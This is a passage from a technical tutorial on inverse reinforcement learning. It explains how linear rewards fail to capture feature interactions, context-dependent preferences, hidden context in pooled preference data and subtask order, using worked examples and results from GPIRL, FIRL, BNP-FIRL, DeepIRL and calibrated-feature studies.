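Splitting a reward into main effects and an interaction explains both examples. The main effect of a feature is the average change in reward from adding it, taken over the cases where the other feature is absent and present. The interaction, as before, is the change when the other feature is present minus the change when it is absent. If z₁ and z₂ are ½ when a feature is present and −½ when it is absent, any reward on the four outcomes can be written as

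r = m + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + I·z₁z₂,

where m is the average reward, a₁ and a₂ are the main effects and I is the interaction. A linear reward has no last term.

Coffee adds 0 away from the desk and 2 at the desk, so its main effect is 1 and the interaction is 2. The radio adds 2 when the television is off and subtracts 2 when it is on, so its main effect is 0 and the interaction is −4. If all four outcomes count equally, main effects account for two thirds of the variance of the coffee reward and none of the variance of the radio reward. The linear learner therefore does well on the coffee reward but learns nothing about the radio reward.

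The learned weight on coffee is 1.43 rather than 1 because maximum entropy IRL fits choices, not rewards. In this example, coffee's two effects are 0 and 2, and exp(1.43) is the average of exp(0) and exp(2), so the weight is a kind of average that is closer to the larger effect. A least-squares fit to the rewards would return the main effects exactly.

Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature would solve both problems, but the designer has to know which products to add, and twenty features have 190 pairs. From 2010 onwards, researchers developed several methods that either search for the right combinations or don't need a list of them.

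### Objectworld

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced Objectworld, a grid where cells near both colour 1 and colour 2 have positive reward and cells near colour 1 alone have negative reward. Each object also has an inner colour, which does not affect the reward and is included only to distract the learner.

The balanced-comparison test shows that no weighted sum can represent this reward. With "near colour 1" and "near colour 2" as features, 11 is better than 01, and 00 is better than 10. The features of the two better cells total (1, 1), as do those of the two worse cells, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total score. Adding features for other distance thresholds doesn't help, because any weighted sum of thresholds is still an additive utility of the two distances, and the four combinations of a short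 or long distance to each colour balance in the same way.

A one-step version shows the likely mistake. The demonstrator's reward is 1 for a cell near both colours, −1 for a cell near colour 1 alone, and 0 for a cell near colour 2 alone or near neither. Maximum entropy IRL learns a weight of 0.43 for being near colour 1 and 1.00 for being near colour 2. It therefore ranks a cell near colour 1 alone, the worst kind, above a cell near neither colour. It also gives a reward of 1.00 to a cell near colour 2 alone, which is worth nothing to the demonstrator.

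Levine and colleagues tested learners on 32 by 32 grids. The agent could step in four directions or stay, and each action had a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. The demonstrations were eight-step paths sampled from a noisy policy that follows the maximum entropy model. The researchers varied the number of paths from 4 to 128 and repeated each test on eight random worlds. To test transfer, they also scored each learned reward on four new worlds with the objects in different places. A learner can do well in the training world by associating reward with features that happen to coincide there, but this fails once the objects move.

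Their own method, GPIRL, represents the reward as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values are correlated at similar inputs. GPIRL stores rewards for a set of reference points and predicts the reward of any other state from the points it resembles. The similarity between states with features x and y is

β·exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²),

where β sets the overall scale and λₖ measures how relevant feature k is. The algorithm chooses the stored rewards, β and the λₖ together. It looks for values that make the demonstrations probable, with a penalty for complicated functions, and a distracting feature ends up with a λₖ near zero. Because the similarity depends on all the relevant features at once, the learned reward can be high near both colours and low near only one.

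With 16 or more paths, GPIRL learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward, even as the number of distracting colours grew. Maximum entropy IRL improved with more paths and with a prior that favours few non-zero weights, but its value difference stayed higher than GPIRL's. The gap was larger when the features were raw distances instead of yes-or-no thresholds. In a linear reward over raw distances, each extra step away from an object has the same effect, so the learner misses the thresholds as well as the interaction.

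These results make linear rewards look worse than they are in general. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods, and would expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL if suitable features were already known. GPIRL also has drawbacks. The computation at each step grows with the cube of the number of reference points, and the search can stop at a poor solution, so the researchers restarted it several times.

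### Learned conjunctions

An algorithm can also handle interactions by keeping the weighted sum and finding the combinations itself. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) proposed such a method, called FIRL. A designer supplies a large collection of simple features, and the algorithm builds logical conjunctions of those relevant to the demonstrated behaviour, such as "near colour 1 and not near colour 2". The designer can then use the learned reward in any new environment where the simple features are defined.

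An algorithm that constructs features must also be able to ignore irrelevant ones. Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with a version of maximum margin planning that trains classifiers to produce new features but does not select among the existing ones. On a driving task with many distractors, this version did no better than the plain linear method.

In the 2011 Objectworld tests, when demonstrations were imperfect, FIRL learned an overly complex reward under which the demonstrator's random mistakes would have been optimal. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) addressed this with a probabilistic version, BNP-FIRL. Each of its conjunctions is defined by a list of the simple features it uses and a list of those it negates. A 32 by 32 grid with four colours has 128 simple features, one for each combination of colour and distance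 threshold. Each can be present, negated or absent, so there are 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, possible conjunctions.

BNP-FIRL cannot try every possible conjunction of features. It starts from a prior that favours few conjunctions and few simple features, without fixing either number in advance. It then repeatedly makes random changes, such as adding a feature to a conjunction, negating one or adjusting a weight, and is more likely to keep those that make the demonstrations more probable. The learned reward is an average over the models the search visits, so a conjunction that explains only a few stray actions has little influence.

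Choi and Kim used an Objectworld reward of 1 near both colours, −2 near colour 1 alone and 0 elsewhere. BNP-FIRL described it with four conjunctions, where FIRL needed 21:

| Conjunction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Colour 1 closer than 3, and colour 2 closer than 2 | 8.61 |
| Colour 1 closer than 3, and colour 2 not closer than 2 | −11.53 |
| The same, and colour 3 closer than 9 | −7.29 |
| Colour 3 not closer than 9 | 0.51 |

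The top two conjunctions are the two regions in the true rule. The other two involve colour 3, a distractor. Where colour 3 is closer than 9, the penalty for being near colour 1 alone is 18.82, which is 2.2 times the reward for being near both colours and close to the true ratio of 2. Where colour 3 is further away, the ratio is only 1.2. A designer can see this error by reading the table, but would struggle to find it in the stored points of a Gaussian process.

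Choi and Kim gathered 20-step paths on ten random worlds and, for each, scored the results on ten new worlds. With optimal demonstrations, BNP-FIRL had a lower value difference than FIRL and about the same as GPIRL. Choi and Kim attribute the advantage over FIRL mainly to BNP-FIRL allowing several conjunctions to apply to the same state, while FIRL allows only one. When the demonstrator explored at random 20% of the time, BNP-FIRL did better than both FIRL and GPIRL.

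### Binaryworld

Objectworld is an easy case because it needs only two conjunctions. Wulfmeier and colleagues designed Binaryworld to be harder. Its reward is positive if exactly four cells in a 3 by 3 block are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

A weighted sum of the nine cells captures little of this reward. Of the 512 possible blocks, the 126 with four blue cells have a reward of 1, the 126 with five have a reward of −1, and the rest have a reward of 0. If every block counts equally, turning a given cell from red to blue changes the reward by −0.11 on average. The nine main effects together account for only 5.5% of the variance, and interactions between cells account for the rest.

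Adding the products of all 36 pairs of cells would not improve the fit. Swapping red and blue everywhere reverses the sign of the reward, since it turns four blue cells into five, but it leaves the product of any two cells unchanged. The coefficients on those products must therefore all be zero. The product of all nine cells alone accounts for 49% of the variance.

In a one-step version of the task, maximum entropy IRL would give each blue cell a weight of −0.10. It would therefore rank an entirely red block highest, even though that block's true reward is zero. It would also rank four blue cells only slightly above five, although the difference between four and five is the most important distinction in the task.

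Wulfmeier and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers to compute rewards. Their method, DeepIRL, computes the best noisy policy for the current rewards and compares how often that policy and the demonstrator visit each state. If the demonstrator visits a state more often than the policy does, that state's reward should rise, and backpropagation turns these corrections into changes to the network's weights. A network with no hidden layers and a single linear output would make the same updates as ordinary maximum entropy IRL.

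The demonstrations came from the optimal policy with 30% random actions. On Objectworld, DeepIRL and GPIRL recovered the reward much better than the linear learner. GPIRL needed fewer demonstrations, but DeepIRL caught up as the number grew. On Binaryworld, DeepIRL had the lowest value difference in the training worlds and in new ones. With 128 demonstrations, it reconstructed the pattern of rewards accurately, while GPIRL's reconstruction was too smooth.

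BNP-FIRL did poorly on Binaryworld because short conjunctions don't help there. Changing one cell changes the number of blue cells by one, so two blocks that differ in a single cell never have the same non-zero reward. A conjunction that leaves out even one cell therefore groups together blocks with different rewards, unless all of their rewards are zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that 2⁹ conjunctions are needed, one for each possible block. Blocks with no reward need no conjunction, but the other 252 each need one that lists all nine colours. A person can state the rule in one sentence by counting blue cells, but expressing a count with "and" and "not" takes many conjunctions.

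GPIRL has difficulty for a different reason, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* explains. GPIRL assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. In Binaryworld, blocks that differ in one cell can have opposite rewards, while two blocks that each have four blue cells can have the same reward even if they differ in eight of their nine cells. In Objectworld, by contrast, cells with the same reward form separate clusters according to their distances from the two colours. The paper's method adds more Gaussian process layers, which transform the features so that blocks with the same reward lie close together.

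In the same paper's tests, both GPIRL and the layered method performed satisfactorily in the Binaryworld training worlds, but GPIRL did much worse on transfer. This fits Wulfmeier and colleagues' observation that GPIRL got the reward right for some kinds of block it had encountered and wrong for those it had not. Testing only in the training worlds would have missed most of the problem.

The neural network succeeded partly because its inputs, the nine colours, contain everything relevant to the reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore also tested a five-layer network that received only the raw contents of each cell and used filters to combine neighbouring cells. This network needed more demonstrations to learn both the features and the reward, but its performance approached that of the network with prepared features.

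### Work since 2015

Nonlinear rewards are now a standard option in IRL, and new papers still use the main benchmark. Much of the recent work tries to allow some interactions between features while keeping the small number of parameters and readable results of linear rewards.

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to the idea of adding products. They start with every state variable, its square and its product with every other variable. Matching the totals of these features matches the averages, variances and covariances of the demonstrated states, whereas an ordinary linear learner matches only the averages. The method then keeps the features that best predict how probable each demonstrated path is. The researchers tested it on three simulated control tasks and scored the resulting policies by their true reward, so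 higher is better:

| Task | State variables only | All squares and products | Selected features | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −467.78 | −220.81 | −216.84 | −156.99 |
| CartPole | 8.4 | 114.71 | 454.9 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −132.32 | −134.64 | −73.50 |

The state variables alone fail on all three tasks. Selection makes a large difference only on CartPole, where the full list of features does much worse than the selected one. But the table is weak evidence about interactions, because CartPole requires keeping a pole upright, at the middle of the range of angles, and a squared angle would help with that even if no two variables interacted.

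*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses no more parameters than a linear reward. It learns one ideal point in feature space and sets the reward to −½d², where d is the distance from that point. With straight-line distance, this reward is a sum of one term per feature, so it can be highest at a middle temperature but cannot represent interactions between features. The hyperbolic version adds a coordinate, √(1 + ‖φ‖²), to each feature vector φ and measures distance along the curved surface where the resulting points lie. The effect of one feature on this distance depends on the values of the others.

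On 32 by 32 Objectworlds with 50 objects, two hyperbolic versions had lower value differences than the linear reward, the straight-line version and the neural network. They also did better in four new worlds. But they are not general replacements for a network, because they cannot represent Binaryworld's reward, which is highest for blocks with four blue cells. Giving all such blocks equal rewards would require the same parameter for every cell. The reward would then depend only on the number of blue cells and would be highest at zero or nine.

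The same paper also fits rewards to the movements of people in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. It uses 26 recorded visits, 18 of them for training, and describes each position by its coordinates and its distances from 13 exhibits. A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the held-out visits better than a neural network with 1,601. For each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, the researchers then compared each model's interaction between the two exhibits with how strongly visitors who came close to one also tended to come close to the other. The correlation was 0.52 for the best hyperbolic model and 0.21 for the neural network.

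They also report a correlation of −0.07 for the linear model, but this comparison is uninformative because a weighted sum has an interaction of exactly zero for every pair, so only rounding errors could vary between pairs. The hyperbolic model's correlation does not establish that visitors value the exhibits in combination either. An interaction in a reward on states depends on being near two exhibits at the same moment, whereas the behavioural measure covers the whole visit. Visitors with a general interest in ceramics would also come close to many exhibits even if they valued each one separately.

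Pooling data from several people can also make features appear to interact when they don't. Suppose two members of a household have linear preferences, one with weights of 2 on the radio and −2 on the television, and the other with the opposite weights. If each makes half of the choices, exactly one appliance is on 79% of the time, and a single linear learner gives both appliances a weight of zero. The right remedy is to separate the two people's choices rather than add an interaction. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) handles demonstrators with different goals and tests this on versions of Objectworld and Binaryworld with several reward functions.

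*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) also separates demonstrators, using a 10 by 10 Objectworld. One of its simulated experts likes cells whose nearest object is red and dislikes those whose nearest object is blue, and another has the reverse preference. Both rewards are linear in the given features. Good results on an "Objectworld" benchmark are therefore evidence that a method can learn interactions only if the paper uses the original reward rule.

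Other recent methods keep the weighted sum but let the features change. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses human answers to learn how context should reshape a feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses maximum entropy IRL with a feature list that can be revised after the robot is in use. A person's verbal corrections determine which features are on the list, and demonstrations determine their weights. Such corrections could supply a missing conjunction without a search through millions of candidates, if the person knows what is missing and can describe it.

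It is often unclear whether a conjunction is missing. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a reward is linear in p features, about p well-chosen comparisons can be enough to generalise to every path. It adds that in practice one generally does not know whether the reward is linear or how to choose those comparisons, and recommends collecting significantly more than p + 1 comparisons.

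## What happens when a preference changes with context?

The context of a choice consists of facts the chooser does not control, such as whether police are near a driver or whether the stove is on in a robot's kitchen. Context can change how much a feature matters. For example, distance from a stove may matter only while the stove is hot. Context can also change whether a feature is good or bad, as when speed is good on a clear road but bad near police.

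The split into main effects and interactions gives an exact boundary between the two cases. If a feature has main effect a and interaction I with the context, adding the feature is worth a − I/2 without the context and a + I/2 with it. These values have opposite signs exactly when |I/2| > |a|. Coffee is on the boundary because it is worth 0 away from the desk and 2 at the desk.

When the preference for a feature reverses between contexts, it violates preferential independence, so no single weight fits both contexts. A change in only the feature's importance is less harmful, because a weight with the right sign still correctly ranks any two options that differ only in that feature, as long as the feature always matters at least a little.

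A fixed weight leads to mistakes when the person trades the feature against something else. Suppose that keeping away from the stove is worth 2 when it is hot and 0 when it is cold, and that the longer way round always carries a penalty of 1. The person prefers the long way when the stove is hot and the short way when it is cold, even though distance from the stove never becomes bad. The robot will go round a cold stove if its weight on distance is above 1, and over a hot one if the weight is below 1.

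### The driver and the police

Suppose driving fast earns a reward of 1 on a clear road and −1 near police, and driving slowly always earns 0. Police are nearby on 10% of steps, whatever the driver does. The demonstrator always makes the better choice, so they drive fast on 90% of steps and earn an average of 0.9 per step.

A maximum entropy learner whose only feature is "fast" drives fast with probability exp(w)/(1 + exp(w)). Fitting stops when this probability reaches 0.9, which gives

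w = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20.

Because the weight is positive, the best policy for the learned reward always speeds. It earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step, only 0.1 less than the demonstrator, and matches the demonstrator's choice nine times out of ten.

If the car moves to a road where police are nearby on 90% of steps, the same policy earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per step, while the demonstrator would earn 0.1. The loss grows from 0.1 to 0.9 per step, although the person's preferences and the learned reward haven't changed.

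If police are nearby in a fraction p of the training steps, the learned weight is ln((1 − p)/p), the log odds of a clear road. The weight therefore depends on how often police were nearby during training, not on how much the driver values speed. If driving fast on a clear road earned a reward of 5 instead of 1, the demonstrator would behave the same way and the weight would still be 2.20.

| Police in training | Learned weight | Best policy for it | Loss with 10% police | Loss with 90% police |
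|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | Always fast | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.41 | Always fast | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 60% | −0.41 | Always slow | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 90% | −2.20 | Always slow | 0.9 | 0.1 |

On the training road, the loss is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it never exceeds 0.5, but on a new road it can approach 1.

The result holds even if the demonstrator is imperfect. A demonstrator who chooses each speed with probability proportional to exp(reward) drives fast 73.1% of the time on a clear road and 26.9% of the time near police. If police are present on 10% of steps, the demonstrator drives fast 68.5% of the time overall, which gives a weight of 0.78. The best policy for this weight also speeds all the time.

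### A feature for the context

An obvious remedy is to tell the learner about the police. Let a second feature be 1 when police are near, with its own weight v. Near police, driving fast now scores w + v and driving slowly scores v, so the learner drives fast with probability

exp(w + v)/(exp(w + v) + exp(v)) = exp(w)/(exp(w) + 1).

Because the police are equally near at either speed, v cancels, and every value of v fits the demonstrations equally well. The value of w is still 2.20, and the best policy is still to always speed. A context feature can never change a linear learner's choice between options that share the same context.

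On a real road, the driver can influence the context somewhat, for example by changing lanes or overtaking. The weight v then affects behaviour, but not in the way the person wants. Suppose that passing a police car takes one fast step or two slow ones, and that the learner has learned v = −1. This adds −1 to the score for passing fast and −2 for passing slowly, so the learned reward favours speeding past the police even more strongly than it would without v.

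Adding the product of the two features to the feature list helps. This product is 1 only when the car is fast and police are near. The true reward equals "fast" minus twice the product, so it is linear in the expanded list. From the noisy demonstrator, the learner recovers the weights 1 and −2 exactly. From the perfect demonstrator, it recovers the right signs, but the weights grow without limit because larger weights always make the demonstrations slightly more probable. In practice, a penalty on large weights keeps them finite.

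Giving speed a separate weight in each context has the same effect as adding the product. Either way, the behaviour near police depends on the data from near police, and a hundred steps of demonstration on the 10% road include only about ten near police.

A model can also represent context as a change in how randomly the demonstrator chooses, instead of a change in the reward. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) does this with a positive function μ, which sets the randomness in each state and is learned along with the reward. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(a, s)/μ(s)), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The paper's motivating example is a taxi driver whose choices are more rational in some parts of a city than in others.

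This captures changes in how strongly a person chooses, but in the one-step driving example it cannot capture a reversal, because dividing w by a positive number never changes its sign. With a positive w, the closest the model can get to slowing down near police is to give speeding and slowing down equal probability there. A car that followed the fitted probabilities would earn 0.85 per step on the 10% road, and a car that maximised the learned reward would still always speed. Bui and colleagues also combine their method with GPIRL's nonlinear rewards, which can represent the reversal.

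### Highway simulations

Several researchers have tested learners on a simulated version of the police example. In 2010, Levine and colleagues used two demonstrators on a highway with many irrelevant features. An "outlaw" driver goes fast except near police, and a "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right lane. Their results for the outlaw driver include two linear learners, maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method, and FIRL, which builds conjunctions of features:

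| Policy | Misprediction | Distance from driver's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| Boosted margin planning, started from a speed feature | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Boosted margin planning | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
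| Random | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

Both linear learners drive at less than half the demonstrator's speed, about as slowly as a random policy. The police interaction cannot fully explain this, because they drive just as slowly after learning from the lawful driver. The distracting features probably contribute, as they do for the standard boosted method (the classifier-training version of margin planning).

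The boosted version that starts from a single relevant feature, an indicator for the lowest speed, behaves more like the learner in the worked example. Its misprediction rate is only 0.6 percentage points above FIRL's, and its average speed is fairly close to the demonstrator's. But in a video of its policy, the car "frequently speeds near police cars". The misprediction rate and average speed don't show this because each combines the two contexts.

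In 2011, Levine and colleagues repeated the police task with GPIRL. The car drives on a three-lane highway at up to four times the speed of the other traffic. The demonstrator drives as fast as possible but avoids going more than twice the traffic's speed when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The features are the car's speed and lane, and its distances to the nearest police vehicle, civilian vehicle, car and motorcycle in different directions. They tested distances as raw numbers and as yes-or-no thresholds, using between 2 and 64 simulated demonstrations of 32 steps each.

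With yes-or-no features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the earlier methods on the training highways, but much better on new ones. The worked example has the same pattern of a small loss in training and a large one elsewhere. Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods learned rewards that were reasonable for the training highway but used the wrong features. With raw distances instead of yes-or-no features, the linear methods had trouble even on the training highways. GPIRL kept its advantage when people drove the car, even though their driving was imperfect.

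A poster by Levine and colleagues shows the reward each method learned from those human drivers for a car at top speed. GPIRL's reward penalises speeding near police, as the true reward does. The linear learner's and FIRL's rewards do not capture this penalty accurately. FIRL can represent the conjunction of "fast" and "near police", so being able to express a preference is not enough if the algorithm cannot find the right conjunction in noisy data.

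Choi and Kim compared BNP-FIRL with FIRL and GPIRL on a similar highway, where actions that change lane or speed fail 30% of the time. They gave the learners 31 simple features: four for speed, three for lane and 24 for distances to four types of vehicle. Given 200 steps of optimal driving, BNP-FIRL did better than FIRL and slightly worse than GPIRL. BNP-FIRL and GPIRL learned rewards very similar to the true one, while FIRL's was very different. Because the comparison does not include a plain linear learner, it is evidence about ways of finding interactions but doesn't show how much worse a learner does without them.

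A car could also have a low value difference but still speed near police, if it makes up for it elsewhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* therefore plots the probability of speeding as well as the value difference, using a car that can reach three times the traffic's speed. After 64 demonstrations, the method with additional Gaussian process layers produced the lowest probability of speeding and the lowest value difference. Both it and GPIRL did better than the linear learners.

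### Calibrated features

These nonlinear methods have to infer from whole demonstrations which facts interact. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) instead ask people directly how context affects each feature. They argue that context often changes the importance of certain features without changing a person's preferences. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot, but the person values safety as much as before.

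Their method replaces each feature φᵢ(s) with a calibrated feature φᵢ′(φᵢ(s), s), a small neural network that takes the original feature and the whole state and returns a number between 0 and 1. For example, the network should give every distance the same value when the stove is off, but give greater distances higher values when it is hot. The reward in their experiments is then a weighted sum of the calibrated features. The network learns which parts of the state matter, so the designer does not have to specify which facts form the context, but the state must include those facts.

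The training data are questions about a single feature. A person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects, for example, the distance from the stove given the context, or says that the two are equal. The network is fitted with the model

P(s₁ over s₂) = exp(φᵢ′(s₁))/(exp(φᵢ′(s₁)) + exp(φᵢ′(s₂))).

When a person answers "equal", the feature doesn't matter to them in that context. Their answers about which state they prefer overall then determine the weights. The calibrated features do not depend on these weights, so someone with different priorities can reuse the features.

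Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people and a robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil over a table. Each task had three features, such as height above the table, and two facts that could change their importance, such as the weight of the block. They compared the method with a neural network that learned a shared representation from up to 50 different training rewards. Every method trained on 100 questions when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The researchers then measured how well each method learned ten new rewards.

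The calibrated features reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many overall preference questions. With 5 to 10 such questions, their accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher. The largest gain came from the block task when only the stove distance depended on context. After five questions, the method ranked 80.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.3% for the best alternative. When context affected all three features, the gains were 3.9 to 9.8 points.

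Part of the larger gain comes from telling the method in advance which feature context affects. When there was only one such feature, the method used all 100 training questions on it, while the alternatives had to infer which feature it was. The simulated people's rewards were also linear in calibrated features, as the method assumes. The method might help less with a person whose features interact in some other way.

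The method had trouble with contexts that rarely appeared in the questions. The researchers sampled the stove's heat from a continuous range, so the stove was almost never completely off. The network therefore failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off.

Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences for how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each feature, which, according to the instructions, should take 8 to 10 minutes. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of the feature, rated each from 4 to 28 for how well it matched their preference, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4.

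| Questions used | Average rating | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original feature) | 12.29 | 3.29 |
| 25 | 19.38 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 22.29 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22.71 | 1.79 |

All three calibrated versions scored significantly higher than the original feature. Ratings were significantly higher with 50 questions than with 25, then levelled off. The participants judged pictures of the feature's values rather than a robot's behaviour, and they did not see the result of any other learning method. The study is therefore good evidence that people can answer these questions, but weaker evidence that the resulting robot would do what they want.

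The participants' preferences also varied. Seven of the twelve gave the general rule that the robot should stay further from a hotter stove, and the other five each wanted something different. One made an exception when the robot was holding a spatula. Six gave the general rule that the robot should keep sharper utensils further from a person, two shared a more specific version, and four had rules of their own.

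### Calibrated features and reversals

None of these experiments tests a reversal. In each of the seven functions that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used for their simulated people, the calibrated value moves in one direction or stays level as the original feature rises, whatever the context. The participants' written preferences do not include a reversal either, such as wanting a robot to approach a stove because it was hot.

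The form of the model allows a calibrated feature that depends on context. A calibrated speed could be 1 for driving fast on a clear road, ½ for driving slowly in either context and 0 for driving fast near police. Multiplying by 2 and subtracting 1 gives the true reward in the police example. Whether the questions would produce this feature depends on how the person understands them. If asked in which state the car better respects speed, one person might choose the state where the speed suits the context, while another might always choose the state where the car is faster.

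A reversal would also make the feature harder to reuse. The network would have learned "appropriate speed", and changing the weight on that feature could not represent someone who likes to drive fast everywhere. A negative weight would produce a driver who speeds near police and drives slowly on clear roads. Distance from a stove avoids this problem because people can disagree about how much safety matters while agreeing that a cold stove is harmless.

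The designer can avoid the reversal by using two features with fixed directions. A driver may like speed because it saves time, which is always good, and dislike it because it risks a fine, which is always bad. The risk matters more when police are present. If the feature list includes both time saved and the risk of a fine, context only has to change the importance of the risk, which calibrated features allow. This gives the same reward as adding the product of speed and police as a feature. The designer has to know that fines are a separate concern, but does not have to specify which facts affect them.

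### Context that the learner cannot observe

No choice of reward function helps if the data omit the context, as with the missing time of day in the coffee example. A neural network given the car's speed but no information about the police recovers the same 2.20 as the linear learner.

Hidden context is especially common in preference data from many people, because the person answering is part of the context. If someone pooled the twelve participants' answers about the stove without recording who gave them, a disagreement between two people would look like one person changing their mind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models using people's comparisons of responses, often uses pooled preferences.

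The usual RLHF method gives each option a score and assumes that people choose between two options by the same exponential rule as before. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects people's answers, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, which here is an option's average share of wins against the other options.

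The reason is similar to feature matching in maximum entropy IRL. Suppose the data contain every pair equally often and the learner can give each option any score. At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals its number of wins in the data. A higher score always means more expected wins, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

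For example, suppose people compare recordings of a car at three speeds. Police are nearby in 40% of cases, but the data do not record which ones. Without police nearby, people prefer fast to moderate and moderate to slow. Near police, they prefer moderate to slow and slow to fast. Fast wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other speeds. Moderate wins 40% against fast and 100% against slow, an average of 70%. Slow averages 20%. The fitted scores are 1.55 for moderate, 1.24 for fast and 0 for slow.

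The learner therefore ranks moderate above fast, although most people prefer fast when comparing the two directly. Fast would have come first if the researchers had left out the slow recordings, so the learner's choice between two speeds depends on whether a third was in the data. Moderate may be a sensible compromise for a car that cannot detect police, but people wanted fast on a clear road and moderate near police. No ranking of speeds alone can represent that preference.

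Counting wins also ignores how much better one option is than the other. In the example with two speeds and police on 10% of steps, suppose the penalty for speeding near police is 20 instead of 1. Driving fast then has an average reward of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 per step, worse than driving slowly. But people who always choose the better option in their context prefer fast 90% of the time, so its learned score is still 2.20 higher than the score for slow. If they instead choose with probability proportional to exp(reward), the score for fast is still 0.65 higher, because even a very large penalty can only change the answers in the 10% of cases with police.

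With only two options, the learner cannot distinguish hidden context from noise. A 90% majority for fast could come from people who always want to drive fast but answer carelessly, or from people who answer carefully but sometimes see police. With three options, the data can help tell these apart. In the example with three speeds, moderate always beats slow, and fast beats moderate 60% of the time. Under the usual model, fast should then beat slow almost every time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

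*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a distribution of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that the option's value may depend on something hidden, and the system can then avoid options that might be very bad. In the original police example, a sufficiently cautious car would always drive slowly and earn 0 per step. This is 0.8 better than always speeding on the road with 90% police, but 0.8 worse on the road with 10%. To do well on both roads, the car needs to detect the police, and a linear learner would still need a feature that multiplies police presence by speed.

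## What happens when the order of subtasks or past events matter?

If a preference depends on the past, the robot needs a record of what has happened. A sensor can detect police near a car, but not that the robot was in the office ten minutes ago. Without a record, a neural network can't express the preference any better than a weighted sum can, though a weighted sum can express it if the robot keeps the right record.

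### Two routes through the same rooms

Suppose a hall has a kitchen on one side and an office on the other, and the state is just the room that the robot is in. The person wants the robot to collect coffee in the kitchen and then go to the office. Starting from the hall, one route is kitchen, hall, office, hall. Another is office, hall, kitchen, hall. Without discounting, both routes earn

R(kitchen) + R(office) + 2R(hall),

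whatever the reward R is. In general, a route's undiscounted return is the sum over states of R(s) times the number of visits to s, and the order of the visits doesn't affect it. The earlier balanced comparison for this preference applied only to weighted sums of two features. This result applies to every function of the state, including one that a neural network computes.

Rewarding moves instead of rooms doesn't help in this house, because both routes contain the same four moves: hall to kitchen, kitchen to hall, hall to office and office to hall. Any Markov reward therefore gives the two routes the same total, even if it depends on the state, the action and the next state.

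Adding information to the state can help. If the state includes whether the robot is carrying coffee, only the first route passes through "in the office with coffee", so a reward for that state favours the right order. But many subtasks leave no trace that the robot could observe later. For example, looking into a room to check that it is empty doesn't change the room.

### Discounting only imitates an order

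As with coffee and the office earlier, discounting lets a reward on states favour one order over another. Suppose subtask A has reward a, subtask B has reward b, and each takes one step. Doing A first earns a + γb, and doing B first earns b + γa. The difference is

(1 − γ)(a − b),

so the robot does the more valuable subtask first. With rewards of 1 for A and 0.5 for B and a discount factor of 0.9, A then B earns 1.45 and B then A earns 1.40.

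These rewards rank "A then B" above "B then A", but doing A twice earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.90, which is more than either, so the robot never does B. "A then B" beats "B then A" only if a is greater than b, and it beats "A twice" only if b is greater than a. No pair of rewards meets both conditions, whatever the discount factor.

The imitation is better when the robot can do each subtask only once, but then it depends on how far away the subtasks are. Suppose the robot can either do B immediately and A one step later, or do A one step later and B the step after that. With the same rewards, doing B first earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.40 and doing A first earns 0.9 + 0.405 = 1.305, so the robot does B first. Raising the reward for A makes no difference, because the robot does A at the same time either way. Someone who wants A first because B spoils it would have to give B no reward or a negative one, and then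 the robot has no reason to do B.

### What a learner without memory does

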